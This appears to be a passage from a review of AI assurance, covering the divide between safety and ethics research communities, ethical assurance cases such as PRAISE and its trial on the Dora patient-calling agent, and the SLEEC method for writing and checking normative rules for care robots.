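Of the institutional causes, company organisation has the best evidence. Most of the people Muhammad and colleagues interviewed said that human-factors experts and vehicle developers had little or no direct contact. One expert said they had direct contact "very rarely, unfortunately", and could reach the developers only through a group leader. Another said the job involved a lot of walking around the company's buildings to meet people. At one company, a few human-factors staff joined the driver-assistance work stream, but many others stayed in their own.

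The interviews also suggest that some of this separation is fairly new. When car makers planned a whole project in advance, human-factors research came before development and fed into the initial specification. Many now use agile development, in which small teams work in short cycles and find out what they need as they go. That early research stage has gone, and the teams often lack the expertise to replace it. One company tried putting a human-factors expert in every team but did not have enough of them. A companion paper, *Requirements Strategy for Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues, 2024), lists the ownership of human-factors requirements among the questions that still need investigation.

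Ten interviews in one country cannot show how common these problems are, and human-factors experts may be inclined to think that their colleagues neglect human factors. Still, when the interviewees describe the causes, they mention short deadlines, too few specialists and the way their organisations are structured much more than incompatible ideas of evidence.

Ethical review has its own staff. Of the 30 practitioners in Rismani and colleagues' study, 11 were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers, and only two were engineers who built systems. Rismani and colleagues recruited people for their work on ethical risk and tried to balance their roles, so these numbers don't show how common each role is in the field. But the advisers reviewed systems and advised project teams rather than working in them. Assurance cases, by contrast, typically come from safety engineers,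 according to *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022).

Outside companies, the division runs through professional life in Britain and internationally:

| | Technical side | Social side |
|---|---|---|
| Standards committees | An IEC committee on industrial control looks after IEC 61508. | ISO has a separate committee for ergonomics. |
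| Professional qualifications | Engineers can register as chartered engineers. | Ergonomists have their own chartered institute, and AI ethicists have no comparable qualification. |
| Conferences | Safety engineers meet at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. | AI ethics researchers meet at FAccT and AIES. |
| Legal duties in Britain | The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 covers risks to workers and the public. | The Equality Act 2010 covers discrimination, and a different regulator enforces it. |

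These arrangements make it easy for specialists to spend a career without working together. It is harder to establish whether they caused the split or followed it, and there are plenty of exceptions. In 1994, a panel of scholars from several disciplines discussed what makes a computer system good, covering both safety and ethics, at a conference on human–computer interaction. Menon and Alexander (2018) presented *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They discussed risk transfer, where a design makes one group safer by exposing another to more danger, and trade-offs between what a system can do and how much risk it brings. McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023) argued for thinking beyond safety in *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club published. However, much of this joint work comes from people at or around the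 University of York, which suggests that it depends on a fairly small group.

Funding only partly follows the division between technical and social assurance. Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council funds BRAID, a programme on responsible AI, while the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported the National Academies' study of safety-critical machine learning. But the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council helped fund Preston and colleagues' work on the human side of assurance.

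Governments can widen the gap through their hiring. In September 2023, the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce announced that it was recruiting technical AI experts "at start-up speed" and that its advisory board would cover AI research and national security. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger objected that technical experts have no special training in deciding whose values an AI system should follow. They pointed to car designers who assumed that seatbelts and crash-test dummies based on the average man would work equally well for women. Vallor and Luger direct BRAID, so they have an interest in the answer, but recruiting only technical experts does leave nobody on the staff whose job is to raise these questions.

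### How wide is the gap?

Two teams have measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matches came from one list, and as mixed if it matched both. They then labelled each author according to the author's papers.

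The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. The figure would be about half if authors chose partners without regard to camp, so they strongly prefer to work within their own. But 51% of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers count as mixed, and the result depends on how the calculation handles them.

In the same study, 73.5% of collaborations involving safety researchers are with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. For every 100 collaborations between the camps, these shares imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, are within a camp. The figures are consistent only if every collaboration in the total is between two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem either to have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or to have assigned each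 of them to a camp. The 83.1% figure describes how specialists behave fairly well, but it describes the whole field poorly because half of the regular authors use the vocabulary of both camps.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the camps is fragile. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging links to 5% of papers, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people are widely connected, rather than from the divide between the camps. Their figures on reach are more informative and show a real but modest gap. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9%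 of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers contain instead of who wrote them. They collected 1,775 ethics papers, from AIES and FAccT, and 1,780 safety papers, from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it integrated the two. They classed the 95.4% of papers that scored below 3 on both scales as disengaged. Only 59 scored high on both, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging. Another 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without much engagement, and 32 attacked the other field's position.

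Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on detecting outliers in data may never mention ethics because the subject did not come up. It is also hard to tell whether 95.4% is unusual without a similar count for two other neighbouring fields.

The labels are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and their scores agreed only moderately with the model's (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then read the model's explanation for each disagreement and changed their own score if the explanation persuaded them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the two sets of scores were no longer independent.

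None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness, meaning whether a model keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile, although about 20% of the disengaged papers did. The bridging papers mostly discuss values and how to build them into AI systems. This result is less prominent but matters more for assurance, because the engineering evidence that a safety case would need stays within one field.

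Both fields share some practical concerns, including opaque models, poor benchmarks and changes in data after deployment. This overlap fits Roytburg and Miller's conclusion that institutions keep people apart more than subject matter does. But neither they nor Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured the institutions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding and the mix of disciplines as open questions, and acknowledge that factors such as private funding and lobbying may be the main causes of the most hostile exchanges.

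A larger problem is that both studies compare AI safety with AI ethics, so neither would show a lack of contact between, for example, railway safety engineers and ethicists. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "self-replication", "power-seeking" and "shutdown problem".

Preston and colleagues' review is much smaller but closer to the question. It covers 22 projects from a York programme on assuring autonomous systems, in fields including healthcare, shipping and quarrying. Only one, on an AI system for the Welsh Ambulance Service, used a method for studying the wider work system. Its researchers observed and interviewed staff, then used what they learned to recommend how the service should use the technology. A few other projects analysed hazards with STPA or a related method, and many consulted users or other interested parties. The project on AI Clinician, the sepsis system, followed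 a York method for building a safety case around a machine learning component. Preston and colleagues thought the project should have covered the unit where doctors would use the system.

One in 22 is a strikingly low count for a programme that aimed to be multidisciplinary, but it should be treated with caution because Preston and colleagues do not give their criteria for judging each project. Their own table describes another project, on managing medication, as focusing on "the clinical system rather than the technology itself", which sounds like a study of the wider work system. Some of the other projects, such as a legal study of autonomous ships, would have had less use for such a study. The reviewers also plan to develop a framework for human-centred assurance, which gives them a reason to find that one is missing. However, they work at the centre that succeeded the programme, so they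 are probably not exaggerating the programme's faults.

### Is some separation useful?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more bridging between the communities but give reasons for caution. Separate communities can pursue different lines of inquiry without a forced synthesis that dilutes both. Researchers who stay out of the argument about values can focus on technical work, and open confrontation sometimes exposes assumptions that polite cooperation would leave unexamined.

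In assurance, there is also a reason to keep reviewers independent. Suppose two reviewers of the sepsis tool each overlook one hazard in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one hazard in 25. If they discuss the tool first and the more confident one persuades the other, that rate could rise towards one in five. An ethicist who has spent two years in the development team may also come to accept the team's view of what is tolerable. Boeing's influence over its own oversight shows how harmful a loss of independence can be.

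The arithmetic applies only to hazards that either reviewer could find alone. Two reviewers working separately could both miss a hazard like the one in Tempe, which came from the combination of the braking design and the operator's job. Reviewers protect their independence by answering to different managers and writing down their findings before they hear each other's. They can still exchange assumptions, such as how many seconds of warning the operator will get, and then review the system again.

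The Swedish human-factors experts wanted to join the development teams because requirements are developed there and outsiders learn about them too late. But an expert who helps write the requirements can no longer judge them independently, so a company needs some specialists inside its teams and others outside. The companies in the interviews did not have enough specialists to work inside their teams.

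## Arguing that a system is ethically acceptable

The invented safety case for the sepsis tool gave no reason why patients should accept the errors the doctors miss. An ethical assurance case is meant to supply such reasons in the form engineers already use for safety.

Porter and colleagues treat safety as part of ethics because avoiding harm is an ethical aim, whereas engineers often think of ethics as an addition to safety. On their view, an assurance case can cover the other parts of ethics too. Burr and Leslie give the example of a power station that runs safely and reliably in some respects while its pollution damages the environment. Widening the top claim from "safe" to "ethically acceptable" brings the pollution and its effects on neighbours into the assurance case.

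### The PRAISE pattern

Porter and colleagues call their version PRAISE, short for principles-based ethics assurance. It is an argument pattern, a reusable outline that a team fills in for one system in one place. The top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. They use "ethically acceptable" to mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

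The word "reasonably" matters because anyone can object to anything. The idea comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asked which principles people could reject if they were all looking for principles that others could accept too. A taxi firm's objection to driverless taxis would fail this test if its only reason was to avoid competition, while an objection from a blind resident who cannot hear the cars coming would probably pass.

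Four principles from medical ethics support the top claim: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Transparency supports all four. Public and private bodies published more than 80 sets of AI principles between 2014 and 2019, and most of the values in them fit under these headings.

The worked example is an imaginary robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. It affects passengers, pedestrians, residents, human taxi drivers, the workers who build and run the cars, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council.

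For each group, the team lists the benefits, how likely they are, how much they matter to that group, and whether they will last. Passengers may get cheaper travel, and residents may get cleaner air. The team then does the same for harms, which include injuries, anxiety, lost work, cameras that film passers-by, and software that detects some kinds of pedestrians less reliably than others.

The autonomy part covers only people in direct contact with the system. The team must show that the service does not manipulate or deceive them, that they can give informed consent, and that they can stop or avoid a car that malfunctions. The team must also show that the cars respond to considerations these people would endorse. For instance, a passenger travelling alone at night might not want the car to stop for a drunken stag party.

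Porter and colleagues leave most of the measurement methods open and call this the main practical limitation of their model. For a real city, the evidence might look like this:

| Part of the argument | Robo-taxi claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Passengers travel more easily, and residents breathe cleaner air. | Fares and journey times before and after launch, air measurements over several years, and interviews about how much these gains matter |
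| Avoiding harm | The operator knows and controls the remaining risks to each group. | Crash and near-miss rates for each group, detection tests with varied pedestrians, and checks on who can see the camera footage |
| Autonomy | People can refuse the service or stop a car, and nobody manipulates them. | Trials in which passengers and bystanders try to stop a car, and a review of what the booking app tells them |
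| Justice | The mix of benefits, risks and limits on choice is fair to every group. | The findings for all groups side by side, and a record of how those groups or their representatives judged them |
| Transparency | Outsiders can check the claims above. | Records of design decisions, and tests of whether lay readers understand the explanations |

Transparency has only a supporting role because more information is not always better. A developer could hide an awkward fact in a thousand pages, and disclosing some details would help an attacker. Porter and colleagues therefore borrow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for good conversation: say enough, say what is true, keep to what is relevant, and say it clearly.

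The justice part directly supports the top claim. The team first looks for unacceptable combinations of roles, in which a group bears risk without any benefit, a group bears risk for a minimal benefit without compensation, or someone at risk has their autonomy unduly limited. If the team cannot remove such a combination, the working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system.

Next, the team checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. Disabled passengers might be unable to board, or poorer residents might have to go further to find affordable transport. The final step is to reach reflective equilibrium between judgements and principles. The team and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, keep proposing changes until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. For instance, the council might agree to publish air-quality data and reconsider the service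 if the air gets worse, and taxi drivers might get retraining.

### Ten deaths, then seven

Suppose that traffic in the robo-taxi area kills ten people a year, eight in vehicles and two on foot. After the robo-taxis arrive, traffic kills seven a year, four in vehicles and three on foot. Total deaths have fallen by 30%, but pedestrian deaths have risen by half.

One year's figures would not be enough to establish either the gain or the loss, because both could occur by chance. If the true average were still two pedestrian deaths a year, there would be three or more in about 32% of years. If the true average were still ten deaths in total, there would be seven or fewer in about 22% of years. We therefore assume that the figures are averages over many years.

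It then matters whether the pedestrians and the people in vehicles are the same people. If 200,000 people all walk and ride in equal measure, each person's yearly risk falls from 5 in 100,000 to 3.5 in 100,000, and hardly anyone has grounds for complaint. Now suppose instead that half of them only ride and half only walk:

| | Yearly risk of death before | Yearly risk of death after |
|---|---|---|
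| 100,000 riders | 8 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 walkers | 2 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |

The service passes a test of total risk, but it fails the justice claim unless the walkers, who bear extra risk, get a benefit in return, such as cleaner air.

It is less clear that the walkers could reasonably insist on a ban. In Scanlon's theory, people object on their own behalf, and many small complaints don't add up to outweigh a large one. Each walker can complain of an extra risk of 1 in 100,000, but under a ban each rider could complain of an extra 4 in 100,000, which is a stronger complaint. The new service also narrows the gap in risk between the two groups, since riders are in more danger than walkers even with the service. A walker might answer that riders choose the danger and get a journey out of it, whereas walkers endanger almost nobody.

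Whether the service is acceptable would probably depend on the available alternatives. Suppose the cars could slow down near crossings, which would bring pedestrian deaths back to two a year but add two minutes to each journey. Without that change, one more pedestrian would die each year to save other people two minutes per journey, and pedestrians could reasonably reject the faster service. If no such measure existed, their objection would be weaker, and the question would become what compensation the operator owes them. It would also matter who the pedestrians were, because if most were children or people too poor to take a taxi, the service would deepen an existing inequality.

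Safety engineers have criteria of their own for acceptable risk. Three common ones give different answers here:

| Criterion | What it requires | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), from British safety law | The operator must take every safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. | Unsettled. The faster service fails if slowing near crossings is reasonably practicable. |
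| At least as good as before, a criterion from French railways | The new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. | Pass, with seven deaths instead of ten |
| Positive risk balance, which a German ethics commission adopted for automated driving in 2017 | Automated driving must cause less harm overall than human driving. | Pass, by three lives a year |

A regulator could apply the last two criteria to each group separately, and the service would then fail both. But the usual versions compare totals, so they cannot detect a transfer of risk from riders to walkers. ALARP comes closer to addressing the walkers' question because it requires the operator to look for the extra measure. However, it covers only the size of a risk and the cost of reducing it, so an operator could satisfy it while one group bore nearly all the remaining risk.

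Burr and Leslie observe that industry norms help to decide what is "reasonably practicable", but that it is unclear whether this approach will work for ethical claims. Industry has decades of practice in pricing a guard rail but very little in pricing a loss of privacy.

### Letting affected people shape the claims

PRAISE is mostly top-down, since its designers chose the principles and the structure. They call it a hybrid because they want affected people to help fill in the template and change it where it does not fit. Burr and Leslie take a more bottom-up approach, in which a team develops its claims during the project by reflecting on its goals, acting on them, and then justifying what it did.

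Their example is a tool that estimates which patients arriving at a hospital are likely to get worse. The team might choose the goal of advancing health equity, then realise that patients also need explanations to take part in decisions. It could treat explanation as part of fairness, treat fairness as part of explanation, put the two side by side, or write two separate cases. Burr and Leslie do not prescribe an answer, but if explanation matters only as a means to fairness, a tool that treated everyone fairly and explained nothing could pass.

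The views of affected people can also provide the link between evidence and claim, which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called a warrant. Suppose the developers adjust the tool so that its scores do not depend on ethnicity, and tests confirm that the adjustment worked. A reader still needs a reason to accept that this is the right kind of fairness for this hospital. Here, the warrant is that a representative group of stakeholders and experts deliberated and chose this kind of fairness.

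Burr and Leslie accept that templates are useful, but think they are more legitimate if they are based on finished cases or public deliberation. They also use a simpler notation than GSN so that non-engineers can take part.

A public meeting may overlook a harm that nobody in the room has experienced but that a template would have prompted them to consider. But whoever writes a template decides what counts as a concern before hearing from the people affected. A sensible team would probably hold the open discussion first, then use the template to look for gaps.

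### Fairness as a case of its own

A team can also argue for one ethical property at a time. In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) do this for a tool that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. They use Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, which the Alan Turing Institute developed with the University of York.

Fairness is an attractive place to start because statisticians can measure several properties that go by that name. One is statistical parity, which means that the tool flags the same share of patients in each group. If 30% of one group and 15% of another will go on to develop high blood pressure, a tool that made no mistakes would flag twice as large a share of the first group and so fail this test. Another measure compares how often the tool wrongly flags healthy patients in each group. A hospital cannot work out from either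 calculation which measure it should care about.

Kaas and colleagues' fairness argument therefore covers the whole life of the tool. Its developers started with 476,000 patient records, selected 42,000, and used the 20 measurements that doctors had recorded most often. Where a value was missing, they filled in the average from other patients. This could matter for fairness because, if clinics rarely weigh patients who seldom attend, the tool will learn about those patients partly from the weights of people who attend more often.

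The developers chose their model types because other diabetes researchers commonly use them, and their performance measures because these were the defaults in a software package. Kaas and colleagues find neither choice unfair in itself, but say a fairness case must justify both. They also ask about fairness to clinicians, who may have to monitor the tool without being given extra time, or be blamed for disagreeing with it.

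The paper sets out the claims that a fairness case would need, but does not establish that this tool is fair. A case about a single property is also easy to pass for the wrong reason, since a tool that is equally useless to everyone may score well on fairness. PRAISE would reveal this problem because it also includes a claim about the tool's benefits.

In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) instead build ethical cases from users' requirements, using the hazard analysis method STPA. They list ethical "losses", such as losing the ability to explain a decision, and work back to features a developer can build, such as a screen that displays an explanation beside each result. They apply the method to software that shortlists job applicants. This gives programmers something much more definite than "respect autonomy", but some of the resulting checks are weak, since an explanation can appear on the screen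 without a rejected applicant being able to do anything with it.

### What happened with Dora

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports the first use of PRAISE on a real system, a voice agent called Dora. Dora telephones patients, asks about their symptoms and decides whether they need to speak to a clinician. The British company Ufonia makes it, and twelve NHS trusts had commissioned it by 2023.

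Dora already had good conventional evidence behind it. In a study of follow-up calls after cataract surgery, it picked out 94% of the patients who needed attention according to an eye doctor (its sensitivity) and cleared 86% of those who did not (its specificity). In routine use, 742 patients completed a call, and 445 of them no longer needed an appointment. When asked if they would recommend Dora, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave it a median score of nine out of ten.

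The most interesting results from the team's four workshops on the pattern concerned clinicians, whom these figures do not cover. Dora might free doctors from dull calls and let them do more skilled work, but it might also leave them with only difficult cases and deprive trainees of routine practice. The team could not tell which would happen, because it depends on how each hospital uses the time saved.

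Individual clinicians also have little say in whether their hospital uses Dora, and little power to intervene once the calls have begun. Yet they might be blamed for a harmful result. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Some of this loss of control comes from the same feature that makes Dora useful, since it can call 80 patients at the same time and no doctor could listen in on all of them.

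The team worried about patients who speak little English, have complex needs or are uncomfortable on the telephone. Even people who cannot use Dora may benefit from shorter waits. At one service, the average wait for follow-up had been six weeks, and the target after Dora's introduction was three to four weeks. The workshops ended with proposals such as letting patients choose a human caller, giving them a number to ring with concerns, and making it clear who is accountable when something goes wrong.

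Porter and colleagues had set three criteria for success in advance: teams can use the pattern in practice, it raises issues that other methods miss, and it leads to concrete changes. The Dora study supports the first. For the second, Kaas and colleagues report that the workshops raised issues that people might otherwise have overlooked, but they did not compare PRAISE with anything else, and a long meeting with a few thoughtful doctors might have raised the same issues. The study had not yet shown the third, because the changes were still suggestions.

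The choice of participants is a bigger weakness. Three of the study's six authors worked for Ufonia and the other three at York, where PRAISE was developed. Patient representatives and frontline clinicians had not yet taken part. The findings about clinicians are still fairly credible, because they were inconvenient for the company. The more reassuring conclusions, such as that the developer had appropriately mitigated the risks to patients, need confirmation from people with less at stake.

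The University of York still presents the Dora study as its evaluation of PRAISE. More recent trials concern related methods. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes pilots of a different framework on two tools, one that tags business documents and one that helps allocate housing. The researchers interviewed outside experts and people who worked on the tools, and they call their evidence exploratory. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, the 2026 study of a digital replica of UK airspace, uses the Turing Institute's method and suggests that engineers can work with it. Its top claim is about accuracy, however, so the study doesn't test whether the method can support a moral conclusion.

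### Can acceptability be broken into parts?

Some medical ethicists reject the four principles altogether. They argue that each hard case is unique, and that people should compare it with clear cases instead of classifying it under principles. Luke Munn criticizes AI ethics principles as meaningless, cut off from engineering practice, and impossible to enforce.

Porter and colleagues reply that comparing cases is compatible with using principles, and that they define their terms, allow for trade-offs, and expect regulators to make ethical claims harder to ignore. They do not say that their principles are the only way to reach an ethically acceptable system. Their reply only partly answers Munn, because a limit on autonomy counts against a system if it is "undue", and they leave the meaning of that word open.

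The Dora team ran into this problem. NHS clinicians already have little choice about the procedures they follow, so imposing one more system on them may not be an undue constraint. But by that reasoning, an employer could take more freedom from people who already have less. This is hard to reconcile with the rule against entrenching inequalities, and Kaas and colleagues leave the question unresolved.

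The parts are also hard to recombine. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that there is no common scale for comparing a patient's health with a doctor's professional skill, let alone with a loss of autonomy, so PRAISE users must compare them through deliberation. That may be the best anyone can do, but it means two honest teams could fill in the same template with the same facts and reach opposite verdicts.

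### Who speaks for the people affected?

A reasonable objection is one that somebody could make, whether or not anybody does. This definition protects people who are absent, such as small children. It also lets a project team decide that absent pedestrians would have no reasonable objection.

Real participation is the obvious remedy, but people may agree because they are tired or badly informed, and powerful groups may refuse every proposal that does not favour them. Rawls suggested that people should choose principles as if they did not know their own place in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that participants can do this, and instead ask them to aim for a result that they could justify to everyone. They also call for good representation of the most vulnerable and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on course. Where individual consent is not feasible, they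 would let trustworthy regulators consent on people's behalf.

Porter and colleagues are more troubled by how to decide which affected people to consider. The robo-taxi also affects miners who dig up its metals, workers who label its training images, and people not yet born. A team that includes them all may never finish, while one that leaves them out may approve a system without noticing that it seriously harms them. Porter and colleagues call the second danger "wilful myopia" and do not offer a rule for avoiding it.

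### Can evidence support a moral claim?

Crash figures can show that a risk is fair only when combined with a moral premise, for example that nobody should bear a risk solely for other people's convenience. A safety case also rests on a value judgement, but engineers can often take that judgement from a regulator.

Burr and Leslie take their standards of evidence from the courts. Evidence must be relevant to the claim and able to change the verdict. Five hundred positive reviews from robo-taxi passengers are relevant to the benefit claim, but they make no difference to the pedestrians' complaint. The top claim must also express a value that the audience already shares, or the evidence will not persuade them.

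Even then, new facts or a good objection can overturn the conclusion. Burr and Leslie regard this as an advantage because many of a system's social effects appear only once people use it. For the same reason, a company cannot finish an ethical case before launch.

### Does a tidy diagram hide disagreement?

In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan with all 14 people on board. The official review, which Burr and Leslie quote, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the work had become a paperwork exercise. An ethical case could also become a paperwork exercise, and a company might use it as publicity.

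Burr and Leslie blame the Nimrod failure partly on the culture of the organisation that wrote the safety case, and argue that a visible argument makes gaps easier to find. They expect that proving ethical cases work will be as hard as it has been for safety cases. Making the argument visible helps only if critics have access to it and the time and knowledge to check it. Burr and Leslie suggest publishing a plain-language version and letting independent auditors see the sensitive evidence.

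Reflective equilibrium adds a risk because it is supposed to end in agreement. If the taxi drivers give in because they expect to lose, the finished diagram may look the same as if they had been convinced. The 2021 rules for GSN allow authors to draw a challenge to a claim beside it. Drivers who still objected could ask for one, and the council would then have to answer it or approve the service with the objection still on the diagram.

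## Turning ethical and legal norms into requirements that can be checked

An ethical assurance case for a care robot might include the claim that the robot respects its user's autonomy. Nobody can build or test for this until someone decides what the robot must do in particular situations, such as when a user who has fallen refuses help. Researchers, mainly at the universities of York and Toronto, have developed a method for making these decisions and checking the results. They call it SLEEC, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it covers. The method turns these norms into normative requirements, which are rules precise enough to check a system against.

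*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) explains the method using ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI helps its user cook pasta and calls for help after a fall or a fire. The project team chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

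### From principles to rules

The developers first list the robot's capabilities, meaning what it can sense and do. Some capabilities raise ethical questions. For example, a camera that can spot a fall can also film visitors. The norms may also require capabilities that the robot lacks. If the robot can tell when its user is unwell, for instance, it needs a way to alert a carer. The list separates events, which happen at a particular moment (such as the smoke alarm sounding), from measures, which the robot can look up at any time (such as whether the user agrees to a call).

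Next, a group that should include ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users identifies the principles that matter for this robot. Besides broad principles like the four in PRAISE, they may draw on laws, professional codes, religious doctrines and local customs. For each principle they choose a proxy, something the robot can detect or do that stands in for it. For ALMI, the user's assent to an emergency call is a proxy for autonomy.

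They then write rules that link events to responses. ALMI's rule on fires is "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". Its rule on falls requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case the robot must not call during that time.

Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rule under which a nursing-home robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot must refuse and explain why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it must open them.

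The word "unless" causes trouble because people read more into it than it means. As Troquard and colleagues point out, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open whether Ana might join remotely from Rome. Similarly, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" does not specify what the robot should do when the user is undressed, so whoever writes the rule has to add that. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects that treating "unless" as a logical "or" leads to inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions.

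*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule language in which the last exception that applies takes precedence. If that exception names no response, the rule requires nothing. This convention is easy to misapply. One rule in the study says that a robot that helps people dress should call support if the user falls, unless the user refuses. The accompanying explanation implies that an emergency should override the refusal. But the printed rule ends with "unless emergency" and names no response, so it requires no call in an emergency. A search for contradictions would not reveal this mistake, because a rule that requires nothing cannot contradict another rule.

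### Checking the rules

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define several ways in which a set of rules can go wrong:

| Problem | What it means | Example for a care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the robot cannot obey every rule. | One rule requires a call during a period when another forbids it. |
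| Redundancy | Deleting a rule would not change what the robot may do. | One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes, but two others already make it do so within 20. |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something that people want to prevent. | No rule mentions the camera, so the robot may film a visitor. |
| Over-restriction | The rules rule out something that the robot ought to do. | The robot should stay with a fallen user for 30 minutes, but it must call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of the call. |

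The York researchers look for conflicts and redundancies with a process algebra, a mathematical notation for systems in which several things happen at once. Their software turns each rule into a description of the sequences of events it allows, with clock ticks to represent time. A program called a model checker then combines two rules and explores every sequence they allow. If it reaches a point where one rule requires a step that the other blocks, it reports a conflict and lists the events that led there.

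The Toronto researchers' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into first-order logic statements about which events happen and when. A satisfiability checker then searches for a history of events that makes all the statements true. To test whether the rules are too restrictive, users add a statement describing something the robot should be able to do. If no history fits both this statement and the rules, the tool highlights the clauses responsible.

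LEGOS-SLEEC considers all the rules together, so it can find problems that arise only from three or more rules, which comparing rules in pairs would miss. However, it does not search for every type of conflict, so the rules may still conflict even if it finds no problems.

### A fall and a fire

Suppose ALMI's user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. In the published table of rules, the refusal forbids a call for four minutes, although the surrounding text says three. Calinescu and colleagues suggest reducing the ban to one minute. The timeline compares the two versions:

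| Minutes after the fall | What happens | With a 4-minute ban | With a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls and refuses a call. | The ban starts. | The ban starts. |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds, so the robot must call by minute 3. | Calling breaks the fall rule, and waiting will break the fire rule. | The ban ends, and the robot may call. |
| 3 | The time limit for the fire call runs out. | If the robot has obeyed the ban, it has now broken the fire rule. | The robot has had two minutes to call. |
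| 4 | The fire call is a minute overdue if the robot has not made it. | The ban ends too late. | No ban applies. |

More generally, let *a* be the time of the alarm in minutes after the fall, and let *b* be the length of the ban in minutes. The robot must call by minute *a* + 2, so it has no lawful option if *a* + 2 ≤ *b*. With a four-minute ban, this happens whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes after the fall. It cannot happen with a one-minute ban if the alarm sounds after the fall, because *a* would have to be −1 or less.

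The two rules can still conflict if the alarm sounds before the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not called yet. It has 30 seconds left to make the fire call, but the user's refusal now forbids any call for 60 seconds. Even with the shorter ban, the rules conflict for falls between one and two minutes after the alarm. Shortening the ban further would narrow this window but never close it, because someone could always fall just before the fire deadline. A robot that called as soon as the alarm sounded would avoid the problem, but the fire rule allows it to wait.

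### What the tools cannot decide

Shortening the ban also affects falls when there is no fire. ALMI would have to respect a refusal for only one minute instead of four. After that, no rule would stop it from calling against the user's wishes, so a robot that called 61 seconds after every refusal would comply. Calling that soon might be right for someone too confused to realise that they are hurt, but disrespectful to someone who knows they only need a little time to get up.

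Getir Yaman and colleagues' language requires a time limit on every ban, so that no rule can disable an action permanently. The stakeholders could keep the four-minute limit and resolve the conflict in other ways. For example, ALMI's rules treat every emergency call as the same event. If the robot could call the fire brigade separately, refusing help after a fall would not have to block the fire call.

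The stakeholders could also give fires priority over refusals, as Calinescu and colleagues do when they describe how the robot's software would apply the rules. That priority would also have to appear in the rules themselves, or a robot that followed it could fail a check against them. Another option is to let a refusal cancel the duty to call without forbidding a call. This would never conflict with the fire rule, but the robot would be free to ignore the refusal from the start.

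A tool can confirm that each of these repairs removes the conflict, but how long a refusal should count is a moral choice for the stakeholders. A team might treat the change from four minutes to one as a technical fix and make that choice without noticing.

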